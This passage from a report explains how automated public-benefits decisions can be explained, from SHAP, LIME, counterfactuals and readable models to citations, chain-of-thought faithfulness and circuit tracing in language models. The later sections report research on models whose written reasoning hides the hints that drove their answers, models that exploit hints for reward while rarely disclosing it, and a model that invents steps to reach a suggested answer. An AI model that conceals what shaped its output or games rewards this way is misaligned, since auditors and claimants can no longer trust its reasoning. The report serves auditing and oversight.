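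Here n is the number of inputs, S is a set of inputs that leaves out i, |S| is the size of that set, and v(S) is the score when only the inputs in S count. The sum runs over every possible S. The second bracket is what i adds to S, and the first is the share of all orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i. With two signals, that share is always one half:

- income change: ½ × (30 − 10) + ½ × (70 − 20) = 35
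- address mismatch: ½ × (20 − 10) + ½ × (70 − 30) = 25

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, showed that Shapley values are the only way to split a score into a sum of contributions that meets three conditions. The contributions and the baseline must add up to the score. An absent input must have a contribution of zero. If engineers change the model so that an input adds at least as much to the score as before, whatever the other inputs are, its contribution must not fall.

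Feature attribution is mainly useful to a caseworker who has to decide what to check first. Shares of 35 and 25 suggest starting with the income records. Engineers can also use the shares across many claims to find an input that matters more than it should.

### SHAP and LIME

The number of sets doubles with every input, so the exact calculation soon becomes impossible. Rotterdam's model had 315 inputs, which form more than 10⁹⁴ sets. SHAP, the method Lundberg and Lee introduced, therefore estimates Shapley values, usually from a sample of the sets.

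Most models can't run with blanks, so when SHAP leaves an input out, it fills the gap with values from other records and averages the resulting scores. A common shortcut treats the inputs as independent of each other, which may create unrealistic records, such as a 19-year-old with a retirement pension. The shares then depend partly on how the model scores those records. They also depend on the baseline, which was a clean file in the calculation above. Using the average claimant instead would have produced different numbers.

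Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced the other well-known method, LIME, in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016). LIME makes many altered copies of a case, runs the model on them and fits a simple formula to the results, usually a weighted sum. It looks for the formula g that minimises

L(f, g, π) + Ω(g)

where L measures how badly g reproduces the original model f on the copies, π gives more weight to copies that are close to the real case, and Ω penalises complicated formulas. The weights in the finished sum are the explanation.

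In the two-signal model, the points LIME assigns depend on how it defines "close". If LIME gives all four combinations of signals equal weight, the best-fitting sum assigns 35 points to the income change and 25 to the address mismatch. These match the Shapley values, but the sum gives the claimant a score of 62.5 instead of 70. If LIME halves a copy's weight for each signal removed, the points become 40 and 30, even though the fraud model is the same. Lundberg and Lee worked out the one weighting that makes a sum of this kind reproduce Shapley values, and a general-purpose version of SHAP uses it.

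LIME usually draws its copies at random, so two runs on the same claim can also give different results. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns users not to overlook this kind of uncertainty. Approximations can still be useful for choosing between models. In Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin's experiments, people without technical training used LIME to pick which of two models would work better in the real world.

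### The smallest change that clears a claimant

Suppose the agency flags every claim that scores above 50. The claim that scored 70 would score 20 without the income change and 30 without the address mismatch. Removing either signal would bring the score below the threshold, so a tenant who can show that one of them is a clerical error doesn't have to dispute the other.

The shares of 35 and 25 don't reveal this. A different model can have exactly the same Shapley values and still flag the claimant after one signal is gone:

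| Signals in the file | Score, model A | Score, model B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 10 | 10 |
| Income change only | 30 | 65 |
| Address mismatch only | 20 | 55 |
| Both | 70 | 70 |
| Shapley value, income change | 35 | 35 |
| Shapley value, address mismatch | 25 | 25 |

Under model B, either signal is enough to trigger a flag, so the tenant would have to disprove both. Someone who has only the Shapley values can't tell which of the two models the agency uses.

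A counterfactual explanation gives the tenant this information directly. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, give the example of a person who was refused a loan on an income of £30,000 but would have received it on £45,000. They argue that explanations should help people understand a decision, contest it or get a better one in future, and that none of this requires explaining the model's inner workings.

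To find a counterfactual, a computer searches for an altered case x′ that solves:

arg min over x′, max over λ: λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the real case, x′ is the altered case, f(x′) is the model's score for the altered case, y′ is the score the person needs, and d is the distance between the two cases. The first term penalises missing the target score, and the second penalises large changes. The computer solves the problem repeatedly, increasing λ each time, until the score is close enough to the target. Starting from different random points can produce different counterfactuals for the same person.

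Wachter and colleagues suggest this distance:

d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

MADₖ, the median absolute deviation, is how far a typical record lies from the median for input k. Suppose claimants' monthly incomes typically differ from the median by $400, and their numbers of recent moves typically differ from the median by one. Correcting an income by $200 counts as 0.5, while removing one move counts as 1, so the search ranks the income correction as the smaller change. Adding up absolute differences also tends to produce answers that change only a few inputs, which makes them easier to read.

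A poor choice of distance measure can produce absurd answers. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, college grades and entrance exam scores, then asked what changes to these inputs would have given each student an average prediction. With a plain squared distance, one student with a college grade average of 2.7 would have needed 8.4, on a scale that normally ends at 4. After they adjusted for how much each input varies, the same student would have needed a 2.9 and a better exam score.

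For black students, the counterfactuals also changed their race to white, which showed that the network's predictions depended on race. But a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged doesn't prove that race had no effect, because it describes only one of many changes that would have altered the outcome.

Counterfactuals can help a claimant who wants to know what to contest. An agency can check one by submitting the altered claim to the model, even if a vendor keeps the model secret. But the smallest change that would reverse the decision may involve a fact that is correct and can't be changed. "You would not have been flagged if you had moved once instead of three times" is of little use to a tenant who did move three times. Wachter and colleagues therefore recommend giving people several counterfactuals. Rudin objects that the easiest change differs from person to person, and that a formula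 for distance can't account for circumstances that aren't in the database.

### Models that people can read

Rudin objects more broadly to explaining black-box models after the fact. If an explanation matched the model perfectly, the agency could use the explanation instead. Any simpler explanation must therefore be wrong in some cases. An explanation that agrees with the model 90 percent of the time is wrong for one person in ten, and readers can't tell which people.

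An explanation can also predict a model's output well while using different inputs from the model. The newsroom ProPublica approximated COMPAS, the commercial risk score from the *Loomis* case, with a formula that included race, and concluded that COMPAS was racially biased. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not use race at all, because age and criminal history are correlated with race and could produce the same pattern. In that case, the formula would summarize the scores without showing how COMPAS calculates them.

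Rudin instead recommends readable models such as scoring systems, which add up a few whole-number points. Doctors have written hundreds of these by hand. The Dutch fraud scorecard had a similar form, but nobody had justified its weights. RiskSLIM, a program by Ustun and Rudin, learns the points from data instead. It chooses a whole number from −10 to 10 for each input, balancing how well the scores fit the data against the number of inputs used.

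One of its scoring systems predicts whether a person will be arrested within three years of leaving prison. A 20-year-old with two earlier arrests, neither for breaking a local ordinance, gets one point for age and one for the arrests. The total of two points means a predicted risk of 73.1 percent. A 45-year-old with the same record loses a point for age, which brings the total to zero and the predicted risk to 26.9 percent. Anyone with the scoring table can check this in a few seconds.

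A rule list is a series of if-then statements that the reader works through in order. The list that performed about as well as COMPAS in Florida predicts a new arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20. Otherwise it predicts an arrest for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, and then for anyone with more than three. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. The program that found this list, CORELS, minimises:

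share of training cases the list gets wrong + λ × number of rules

If λ is 0.01, CORELS adds a rule only if it reduces the error rate by at least one percentage point.

Short models are also less vulnerable to typing errors. COMPAS needs more than 130 facts about each person. If clerks enter 1 percent of them wrongly, about 73 percent of forms contain at least one mistake, compared with 3 percent for a model that needs three facts.

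An additive model calculates a separate contribution for each input and adds them up:

score = baseline + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …

The agency can plot each contribution as a curve and see, for example, how the score rises with the number of moves. Researchers at Microsoft developed a modern version, the explainable boosting machine, according to *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025). It can include extra terms for pairs of inputs.

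For the two-signal model, such a machine could show a baseline of 10, plus 20 for the income change, 10 for the address mismatch and 30 more if both are present, for a total of 70. The Shapley values split the extra 30 evenly between the signals, raising 20 to 35 and 10 to 25. When the 30 is listed separately, a reader can see that removing either signal also removes those points.

The apartment experiments suggested that readable models are more useful for approving or auditing a system than for reviewing its outputs one at a time.

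### What readability costs in accuracy

A competition held by the credit-scoring company FICO in 2018 supports Rudin's claim that readable models lose little accuracy. FICO asked researchers to build a black box and then explain it. Rudin's team instead submitted an additive model, which performed as well as the black boxes and won a prize.

Larger comparisons mostly support Rudin. In *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data*, Krishnamoorthy (2026) tested several methods on 40 datasets, 24 of them real-world. Krishnamoorthy measured AUC, the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen positive case, such as a fraudulent claim, higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Random guessing gives 0.5. Krishnamoorthy's own readable method came within 0.014 of the average AUC for carefully tuned black boxes that, like Rotterdam's model, combine many decision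 trees. Explainable boosting machines did slightly better than Krishnamoorthy's method.

*Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) reports a similar result for health survey data. An explainable boosting machine scored 0.8430, compared with 0.8439 for a tree-based black box and 0.8440 for TabICL, a large pretrained model for tables. The researchers had decided in advance to treat differences below 0.005 as unimportant. The explainable boosting machine took 0.1 seconds to make predictions for all 88,413 people in the test, while TabICL took more than 19 minutes on a graphics processor.

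Simpler models are less dependable. *XNNTab* (2025) compares methods by their F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and drops when a model misses cases or raises false alarms. On one dataset, logistic regression, a basic weighted sum, scored 0.701 and XGBoost, a black box built from many decision trees, scored 0.716. On another, logistic regression scored 0.358 and XGBoost scored 0.974. An ordinary decision tree scored 0.932 on that second dataset, so an agency that tried only logistic regression on similar data might wrongly conclude that it needed a black box.

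Agencies will find it hard to know in advance which readable model will work. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, tested 16 kinds of readable model on 216 datasets. For tasks that sort cases into two groups, such as fraudulent and honest claims, no kind was consistently best, and the characteristics of the data did not reliably predict which would perform best. Models designed to be very small also took much longer to train. An agency would have to try several kinds on its own records, which requires technical staff that many agencies lack.

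Among interpretable models, the most accurate are also the hardest to read. An explainable boosting machine with hundreds of curves and pair terms can be inspected, but few people would study all of it. Krishnamoorthy's method is more compact, with 14 to 28 times fewer parts than the tree-based black boxes. A benefits agency may reasonably accept its small loss of accuracy to get a model that a hearing officer can read.

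Rudin explains these results by arguing that limited data usually allow many different models with nearly the same accuracy. If this group, called a Rashomon set, is large enough, it probably includes a simple model. Rudin proposes banning black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions whenever an equally accurate readable model exists. A milder proposal would require organisations that introduce a black box to report how well readable methods perform. Agencies could adopt the milder rule themselves by writing it into their purchasing requirements.

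### Methods that disagree about the same case

An agency that keeps a black-box model has to choose a method for explaining it, and the choice can determine which reasons people see. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) compared six attribution methods, including LIME and a version of SHAP, in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. One test used a neural network trained on seven facts about each defendant in the COMPAS data. For 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, the two methods' rankings of these facts were negatively correlated for some defendants, so facts near the top of one ranking tended to be near the bottom of the other.

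The methods disagreed more on credit data with 20 inputs, perhaps because more inputs can be ordered in more ways. If so, they could disagree even more on a model like Rotterdam's, with 315 inputs. They disagreed at least as much on neural networks as on logistic regression. On images, however, LIME and SHAP mostly agreed.

Krishna and colleagues also interviewed 25 data scientists, and 21 had met such conflicts. One described a refused loan for which two methods gave opposite answers on whether a bankruptcy had counted for or against the refusal. In a separate survey, the researchers showed people pairs of conflicting explanations and asked how they would choose between them. In 86 percent of responses, people relied on an arbitrary rule, such as a favourite method, or did not know what to do. An agency faced with conflicting explanations could pick the method that gave the most presentable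 reasons, and a claimant would have no way of noticing.

In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, Selbæk and Hammer (2026) propose comparing methods by adding up the effects that each one assigns to a model's inputs and checking how close the total comes to the model's prediction on new cases. SHAP did best on real data, where inputs tend to be related. When inputs were independent, it was slightly worse than partial dependence plots, which show how the average prediction changes with one input.

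Selbæk and Hammer also damaged explanations on purpose to see whether existing quality measures would score them lower. Two common measures, complexity and sparseness, scored the damaged explanations higher than the intact ones. An agency should therefore be wary of a vendor who cites a high "explanation quality" score. Their own test measures how much information an explanation carries about the model as a whole, but not whether a claimant would understand it.

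Some of the disagreement cannot be removed. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that when inputs are closely related, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete at once. Suppose the housing model uses both the income a tenant declares and the income their employer reports. These usually move together, so two equally accurate models could rely on different ones, and the agency might switch between such models just by retraining on newer claims. If the ranking stayed the same after the switch, it would be wrong about at least one of the models, so a faithful ranking would have to change. The agency can avoid the problem by not ranking the two incomes against each other, but the ranking is then incomplete.

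The main reason given in a tenant's letter could change from one month to the next even though nothing about the tenant had changed. *The Attribution Impossibility* includes a template for disclosing this instability to regulators. Reporting related inputs as a group, such as "your income records", would also help.

### Explanations that hide or mislead

The methods described so far can disagree even when everyone is honest. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) showed in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* that a dishonest developer can also control what these methods report. They built models that judged real people's records purely by race or gender, yet LIME and SHAP attributed the decisions to harmless inputs. Both methods query a model with artificial cases that often look different from real ones, so a developer can build a model that treats the two differently.

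An agency should therefore not accept a vendor's SHAP report as proof that a model doesn't discriminate. It can compare the model's error rates between groups on real claims, as in the earlier example of recent movers. This comparison doesn't depend on an explanation method. Access to the model itself would be even better.

Attributions can mislead even without manipulation. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) studied methods, such as SHAP, with two properties that researchers often cite as strengths. A "complete" method's shares add up to the difference between the score and the average score. If the inputs don't interact, a "linear" method gives each input the share it would have on its own.

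Suppose an official uses such a method to decide whether raising an input would increase or reduce the score. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that in the worst case:

sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

Sensitivity is the official's chance of being right when the model behaves one way, and specificity is the chance when it behaves the other way. For someone who ignores the model and flips a coin, the two add up to exactly 1. The proof constructs two models that have the same attribution for a case but respond in opposite ways to a change in the input. Models A and B above illustrate the same problem more simply. Increasing an input with a positive share may not increase the score, and changing an input with a share of zero may still affect it.

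Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials in which researchers concluded from Shapley values near zero that certain entry criteria had no effect on how well a treatment seemed to work.

The theorem applies only if the model belongs to a family flexible enough to include many irregular shapes, as neural networks do, and the baseline includes cases outside the range the official is asking about. For a linear model, SHAP values do show which way a change would move the score. The theorem is also a worst-case result, so it doesn't prove that SHAP fails on any particular agency's model. But when Bilodeau and colleagues trained neural networks on real tables and images, conclusions drawn from SHAP values about the effect of a change were close to random guessing. LIME and other local methods sometimes did better on simple tables, though not on images.

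Their remedy is to decide exactly what one wants to know and then query the model many times. To find out whether a different income would have cleared a tenant, an official can change the income and run the model again. SHAP values instead divide the gap between the tenant's score and an average score among the model's inputs.

### Checking a reason against the statute

Even a perfectly faithful explanation describes only the model. The system that Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla built for CalFresh, California's food assistance programme, instead checks whether the reason in a notice supports the outcome under the regulations. It is "neuro-symbolic": it combines a language model, which handles the text, with software that applies formal logic. It can check decisions made by a person, a set of fixed rules or a learned model.

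The system has two inputs. One is the state's eligibility regulations, and the other is a set of published appeal decisions, from which the researchers extracted the county's explanation, the outcome and the facts. It then works in four steps:

1. Software builds a vocabulary of legal concepts from the regulations, such as "household" and "gross income", and merges terms with nearly the same meaning.
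2. A language model, OpenAI's o1, translates each provision into a logical rule and keeps the citation with it.
3. The same language model translates the county's explanation into that vocabulary, and the system adds the facts of the case.
4. A solver, a program that tests whether a set of statements can all be true together, looks for contradictions. If it finds one, it returns a small group of conflicting statements and the provisions they come from.

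In one case, San Diego County ended a single person's benefits because their gross income was too high. They earned $728.11 a month and received $1,950.30 in unemployment benefits, for a total of $2,678.41, which exceeded the system's limit of $2,082. The relevant rule makes an applicant ineligible if gross income exceeds the limit for the household's size, so the reason, the facts and the outcome were consistent. When the researchers changed only the outcome, to "eligible", the solver found the contradiction and identified the provision on gross income.

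The appeal decision also shows how easily a translation into logic could go wrong. It lists two income limits for a person living alone, a standard limit of $1,354 and a limit of $2,082 for people in a special category. This person's income was over both. An income of $1,700 would be over only the standard limit, so the result would depend on whether the system applied the right one.

Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla tested 50 cases, ten each on income, residency, citizenship, resources and student status, plus a copy of each with the outcome reversed. The solver classified every case correctly in four of the categories and 90 percent of cases in the student category. It was less reliable at identifying the provision at fault, with F1 scores ranging from 0.51 for income to 0.83 for citizenship.

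The test was easy because the researchers created all of their faulty examples by reversing outcomes, producing notices that, for example, approve someone because their income is too high. Few counties would send such a notice. A real faulty notice is more likely to apply an outdated limit or overlook an exemption. The researchers also chose cases that depended on a single provision, while real decisions often involve several. The results show that the system can recognise a plain contradiction, but not how many defective notices it would catch.

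The system also can't settle questions that the regulations leave to an official's judgment. If the language model mistranslates a provision, the system will repeat the error in every case that involves it. The solver doesn't check whether the facts it receives are true, so a notice based on the income of another person with the same name would pass. The researchers have not tested the system in an agency's daily work.

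### Which methods could supply a legally usable reason

To be legally usable, a reason must be one that the agency acted on and that the law recognises as a ground for the decision. Attribution, counterfactuals and readable models can help show what the agency acted on, but not whether the law allows it as a ground.

An inherently interpretable model comes closest to providing a legally adequate explanation when its inputs are legal criteria. If a rule list refuses a claim because income exceeds the limit, the reason is both exact and lawful. But the agency hardly needs machine learning in that case, because the statute already contains the rule.

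An agency could use a counterfactual to support a notice of suspension if the law allows it to suspend payments because of the fact cited. For example, "We would not have suspended your payments if your address had matched your tax record" tells the tenant that the agency found a mismatch, which the tenant can disprove. The agency can test the statement before sending it. The EU Court of Justice has suggested that counterfactuals might satisfy the GDPR.

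Feature attribution is weaker support for a refusal because the reasons it gives can change with the method and the baseline. A list of the main factors may be enough under credit law, which doesn't require lenders to explain how each factor affected the decision. A public agency that uses attribution in its notices should choose the method and baseline in advance, and rerun the model without each listed factor in turn to check that it mattered.

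Attribution may be more useful for explaining why a result changed. People in Idaho's Medicaid programme could see how the software had calculated their budget but not why it was lower than the year before. Shapley values, using the previous year's record as the baseline, would divide the reduction among the answers that had changed. Because Idaho's tool only added and subtracted fixed amounts, the division would be exact, unless the state had also changed those amounts.

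The housing agency's caseworkers must find the grounds for a refusal outside the fraud model, so these methods are probably most useful for showing them where to look. An attribution can point a caseworker to the payslips, and a counterfactual can show whether the model would still flag the tenant if the address were corrected. A check against the statute can then confirm that the refusal letter cites a provision that covers what the caseworker found.

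## Explaining the output of language models and AI agents

Attribution, counterfactuals and readable models suit systems that turn a fixed list of facts into a score. Federal agencies are starting many projects that instead use language models, which read whole files and write letters. Suppose the housing agency gives its caseworkers an assistant that reads a claim, looks up the rules and drafts the decision letter.

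One draft refuses a tenant because the household's monthly income of $2,450 is over the limit of $2,300. The figure matches the payslips, but it includes $300 of one-off back pay owed from the year before, which the agency's manual excludes. The tenant's countable income is $2,150, so the refusal is wrong. The file also contains a note from the caseworker who took the tenant's first phone call: "Probably over income."

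The assistant may have failed to find the rule on back pay, found it and misapplied it, or followed the note. The letter would read the same in each case, but the agency would have to fix the search in the first case, the model in the second, and the practice of leaving such notes in the file in the third.

### Why methods for scores carry over poorly

To use Shapley values, engineers need a number to divide and a manageable list of inputs to divide it among. A letter is not a number, but a language model writes it one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and calculates a probability for every possible next token. Engineers could therefore try to explain the probability of the word "refuse". But by the time the model reaches that word, it may already have written "your income is over the limit", which makes a refusal almost certain. An attribution method would then give most of the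 credit to that sentence and little to the payslips, the manual or the note.

Text inputs are also hard to analyze. Rotterdam's 315 inputs were already far too many for an exact calculation, and a claim file can run to thousands of words. Single words also mean little by themselves. If a method deletes "not" from "do not count one-off back pay", the rule reverses and the draft may change completely. The method will then rate "not" as very important, which is true but doesn't help a caseworker.

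Removing whole documents is more informative. The agency can delete the caseworker's note, run the assistant again and see whether it still refuses the claim. One rerun isn't enough, because language models usually choose tokens partly at random and can produce different letters from the same file. If the assistant refuses the claim in 60 of 100 runs with the note and in 20 of 100 without it, the note clearly affects the outcome. The agency still won't know whether the note caused the refusal in this particular draft, because the assistant sometimes refuses the claim without it.

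AI agents make explanation harder. An agent is a system in which a language model takes a series of actions, such as searching a database or opening a record, and uses each result to choose the next. If the housing assistant wrongly records the income as $2,450 in its third step and compares it with the $2,300 limit in its twelfth, even a perfect explanation of the twelfth step would not reveal the error in the third.

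### Citations and retrieved passages

The simplest way to make a draft easy to check is to have the assistant cite its sources. Many systems do this with retrieval. Software splits the manual into passages and converts each one into a list of numbers that roughly represents its meaning. It converts the assistant's query in the same way, finds the passages with the closest numbers and adds those passages to the text the model reads. The model then writes its draft with a reference for each claim.

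A caseworker can follow a reference without knowing anything about the model. But a citation does not prove that the passage influenced the draft.

*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) explains that a citation can fail because the source does not exist or because it does not support the claim. If an assistant cites only the agency's own manual, the agency can automatically check that each cited section number is real, but someone has to read the section to confirm that it supports the claim.

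Language models often cite pages that don't support their claims. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, tested 14 language models that searched the web and wrote reports with citations. Software extracted each claim and fetched the page it cited, and another language model judged whether the page supported the claim. For the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94 percent of the links worked and at least 80 percent of the pages were on the right topic, but the pages supported only 39 to 77 percent of the claims, depending on the model. A reviewer who clicks a link and sees a relevant page could easily assume the claim is correct.

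When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on searches and other tool uses from 2 to 150, the share of citations that supported their claims fell from 79 to 17 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and from 80 to 58 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The links still worked and led to relevant pages. The researchers suspect that models mix up facts when they have to combine too many sources. This is a reason for the housing agency to give the assistant one well-organised manual instead of every document on its network.

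The exact percentages deserve some caution. The judging model marked uncertain cases as unsupported, and the software applied a citation at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it. Both choices probably lowered the scores. People reviewed only 50 to 100 of the judgments. OpenAI and Anthropic have also released newer models since then.

*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* reports citation accuracy ranging from 78 percent for OpenAI's research agent to 94 percent for Claude with web search, on a benchmark that supplied some of Onweller and colleagues' questions. On another benchmark, based on questions from real users, the best system scored 65 percent for citation quality. If each citation independently has a 94 percent chance of being right, a letter with five citations has about a 27 percent chance of containing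 at least one error. At 77 percent accuracy, that chance rises to about 73 percent.

An agency should therefore measure citations on its own letters. *DeepTRACE* (2025) defines two useful measures:

- citation accuracy = citations that support their statement ÷ all citations given
- citation thoroughness = citations that support their statement ÷ all the supporting citations the system could have given

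In its worked example, an answer has seven citations, four of which support their statements, so accuracy is 4/7. There are ten supporting links between statements and sources, and the answer cites four of them, so thoroughness is 4/10.

The refusal letter could get full marks on both measures because it correctly cites the payslips for the income of $2,450 and the manual for the limit of $2,300. The letter is wrong because it leaves out the rule on back pay, and neither measure covers missing rules. The agency could reduce this risk by making the assistant cite the list of excluded income in every decision about income, even when it finds nothing to exclude. A caseworker would then see the rule next to the payslips.

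### Whether the reasoning text discloses what mattered

Many recent models write out reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. The housing assistant might write that it will add up the payslips, look for the limit and compare the two. This text can leave out something that affected the answer, such as the caseworker's note, so an auditor cannot assume it is a full explanation.

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, tested whether models' written reasoning discloses what influenced their answers. They gave models multiple-choice questions with a hint that pointed to one answer. When the hint changed the model's choice, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it in only 25 percent of cases and DeepSeek-R1, from a Chinese company, in 39 percent, according to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026). Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that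 mentioned it, so an auditor can't assume that a more detailed account is more honest. Further training that rewarded results improved disclosure only modestly before the gains levelled off. When training instead led models to exploit hints to earn rewards, they disclosed this less than 2 percent of the time.

Young ran a larger test on 12 models whose weights are public. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and then again with each of six kinds of hint, all pointing to a wrong answer. The models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases. Another language model then judged whether the reasoning text presented the hint as a basis for the answer. The reasoning did so in 69.7 percent of those cases, with rates ranging from 39.7 percent for the worst model to 89.9 percent for the best. Model size explained little of the difference.

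Disclosure varied with the kind of hint. The last column of this table gives a rough counterpart for each kind in a claim file. Young did not test these counterparts.

| Hint | Disclosed | Counterpart in a claim file |
|---|---|---|
| "You chose this answer in a previous conversation" | 35.5% | An earlier refusal of the same tenant |
| "A Stanford professor believes this is the answer" | 53.9% | A caseworker's opinion |
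| An answer key in the question's metadata | 69.9% | A database field that already reads "refused" |
| The answer an automated grading system expects | 77.7% | The outcome a quality check expects |
| An answer from unauthorised access to the answer key | 79.4% | Data the agency had no right to use |

Models disclosed earlier answers and expert opinions least often, and claim files are full of both. The rate for the professor hint depends heavily on the definition of disclosure. Young's second method, which counted phrases such as "the professor believes" as disclosure, gave a rate of 97.3 percent instead of 53.9. Models thus seem to have mentioned the professor nearly every time, but often without giving the opinion as a reason for their answer. Similarly, the housing assistant could mention the note, write that it will decide from the payslips alone, and still lean towards refusal because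 of the note.

Measurements of how faithful a model's reasoning is vary with the test. DeepSeek-R1 disclosed hints 39 percent of the time in Anthropic's test and 74.8 percent in Young's. Young attributes the higher figure partly to more explicit hints and a broader definition of disclosure, and adds that the model may have changed between the tests. In a third test, *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025) found a rate of 59 percent, compared with 7 percent for a DeepSeek model not specially trained to reason. Models trained to reason do seem to disclose more than older ones, but a vendor could choose the test that makes its product look best.

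*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found unfaithful reasoning even on ordinary questions with no planted hints. One sign is that a model gives the same answer to two contradictory questions and argues differently for each. The housing agency could easily check for this by asking the assistant in one run whether the tenant's income is over the limit, and in another whether it is within the limit. If the assistant answers yes to both, at least one of its arguments is wrong, however sensible it sounds.

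A claimant who sees only the final answer learns even less. Young's keyword search found mentions of the hint in about 87.5 percent of the reasoning texts but only 28.6 percent of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the figures were 93 percent and zero. A keyword count is crude, and a model that has to pick one of four options has little reason to discuss a hint in its answer. Still, the agency should store the reasoning text with each draft, if the vendor provides it, because the letter may leave out what the reasoning mentioned.

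If a model's reasoning text mentions an improper factor, such as the tenant's nationality, someone should investigate. But an agency learns very little about whether nationality played a part when the text doesn't mention it. To find out, the agency can rerun old files with and without the factor, as with the caseworker's note.

The agency can avoid the problem for calculations. Young describes a method called Faithful CoT, in which a language model translates a question into a short program and a computer runs it. The housing assistant could extract the figures and write 2,450 − 300 = 2,150, and ordinary software could compare the result with the limit. The program actually produces the answer, and anyone can read it. The model may still extract the wrong figure or fail to subtract the back pay, but a caseworker can spot either error much more easily in a line of arithmetic than in a page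 of prose. The method doesn't work for questions that are hard to translate into code, such as whether a tenant had a good reason for missing a deadline.

### Tracing features and circuits inside the model

Interpretability researchers try to trace a model's calculations instead of relying on what it writes about itself. They start from its activations, the numbers that its internal units, called neurons, produce as it processes a text. A single neuron usually responds to several unrelated things, so a list of active neurons explains little.

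A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites these activations in terms of "features", which are often easier to interpret. For a set of activations a, it looks for an approximation

â = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

where b is a constant, each d is a fixed pattern of activations that represents one feature, and each f is how strongly that feature is present. Training minimises

‖a − â‖² + λ × (f₁ + f₂ + …)

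The first term penalises a poor approximation. The second penalises the use of many features at once, so only a few are active on any given text. Researchers then label each feature, for example "Texas", by looking at the passages that activate it most. A transcoder is similar, but it learns to reproduce what part of the model does to its input, which lets researchers trace how features affect one another.

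In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied a transcoder with 30 million features to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They drew attribution graphs, in which the points are features and the lines show how much each feature contributes to others and to the next token. A part of the graph that carries out a particular task is called a circuit. Researchers can establish such links by changing one component at a time, but *ADAG* (2026) notes that this takes a lot of computation, so recent methods estimate the links from how sensitive each component is to small changes in the others.

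In one example, the model had to complete "the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The graph showed features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". It also showed a direct path from Dallas to Austin. To check that the Texas step was real, the researchers suppressed the Texas features in the original model and activated features for California instead. The model then answered "Sacramento".

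This is much stronger evidence than the model's own account. In another case, Lindsey and colleagues observed the model working backwards from an answer suggested in the prompt. It made up an intermediate result so that its written reasoning would reach that answer. If the housing assistant did something similar after reading "Probably over income", its reasoning text would contain a plausible income figure, and someone would have to check the internal calculation or the payslips to find the problem.

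Tracing can also suggest why a model makes things up. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for being unable to answer a question were active by default, and features for familiar names suppressed them. In one case the model seems to have invented a paper because it recognised the author's name but didn't know what the author had written. Developers can use such findings to improve a model, even if the findings are never included in a letter to a claimant.

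However, Lindsey and colleagues say that the method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even those successes capture only a small part of what the model does. The graph describes a replacement model that imitates the original imperfectly, and it represents the gaps between the two as "error nodes" that nobody can interpret.

The method also takes as given the model's attention patterns, which determine how information moves from one part of a text to another. An auditor reviewing the refusal letter would want to know why the assistant drew on the caseworker's note and not the rule about back pay, and attention is probably a large part of the answer.

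Labour is another obstacle. Researchers usually need one to two hours to understand a graph's overall picture, and longer to confirm it. Anthropic says the work takes a few hours even for prompts of only tens of words, and that the method must improve before it can handle the thousands of words in a modern model's reasoning. Each graph typically explains one token, so a letter of 400 tokens would need 400 graphs, or at least 400 hours of work. An auditor would trace only the few words that matter most, but would first have to identify them.

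Language models can do some of this work. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, had GPT-5 mini label the features in each graph and group those with related meanings, which is the slowest step by hand. This cost between 3 and 61 cents a graph, depending on the graph's size. In 97 of 100 questions like the one about Dallas, one of the groups represented the intermediate state or country. Suppressing that group made the correct answer less likely and amplifying it made the answer more likely, so the group affected the model's answer and was not just a plausible label.

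These questions were short and had a known structure, and the researchers used a small open model. When Patel and colleagues tried arithmetic, the labels were too coarse to capture how the model calculated, which is discouraging for anyone who wants to check an income assessment. They also ran the system on 1,000 Wikipedia snippets, from which it picked ten graphs for people to review, and two of those were interesting. That is a good result for a researcher looking for ideas, but an auditor has to explain a specific case.

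Researchers haven't agreed on which units to trace either. *ADAG* cites a finding that circuits made of ordinary neurons are about as sparse as circuits made of sparse autoencoder features, which weakens one argument for building the features. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) combines tracing with reasoning text by building small circuit graphs for individual sentences of a model's reasoning, to find where the text and the internal calculation diverge. If this method became reliable, it would give auditors the faithfulness test they lack, but it would still require access to the model's weights.

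### What an agent did and why it did it

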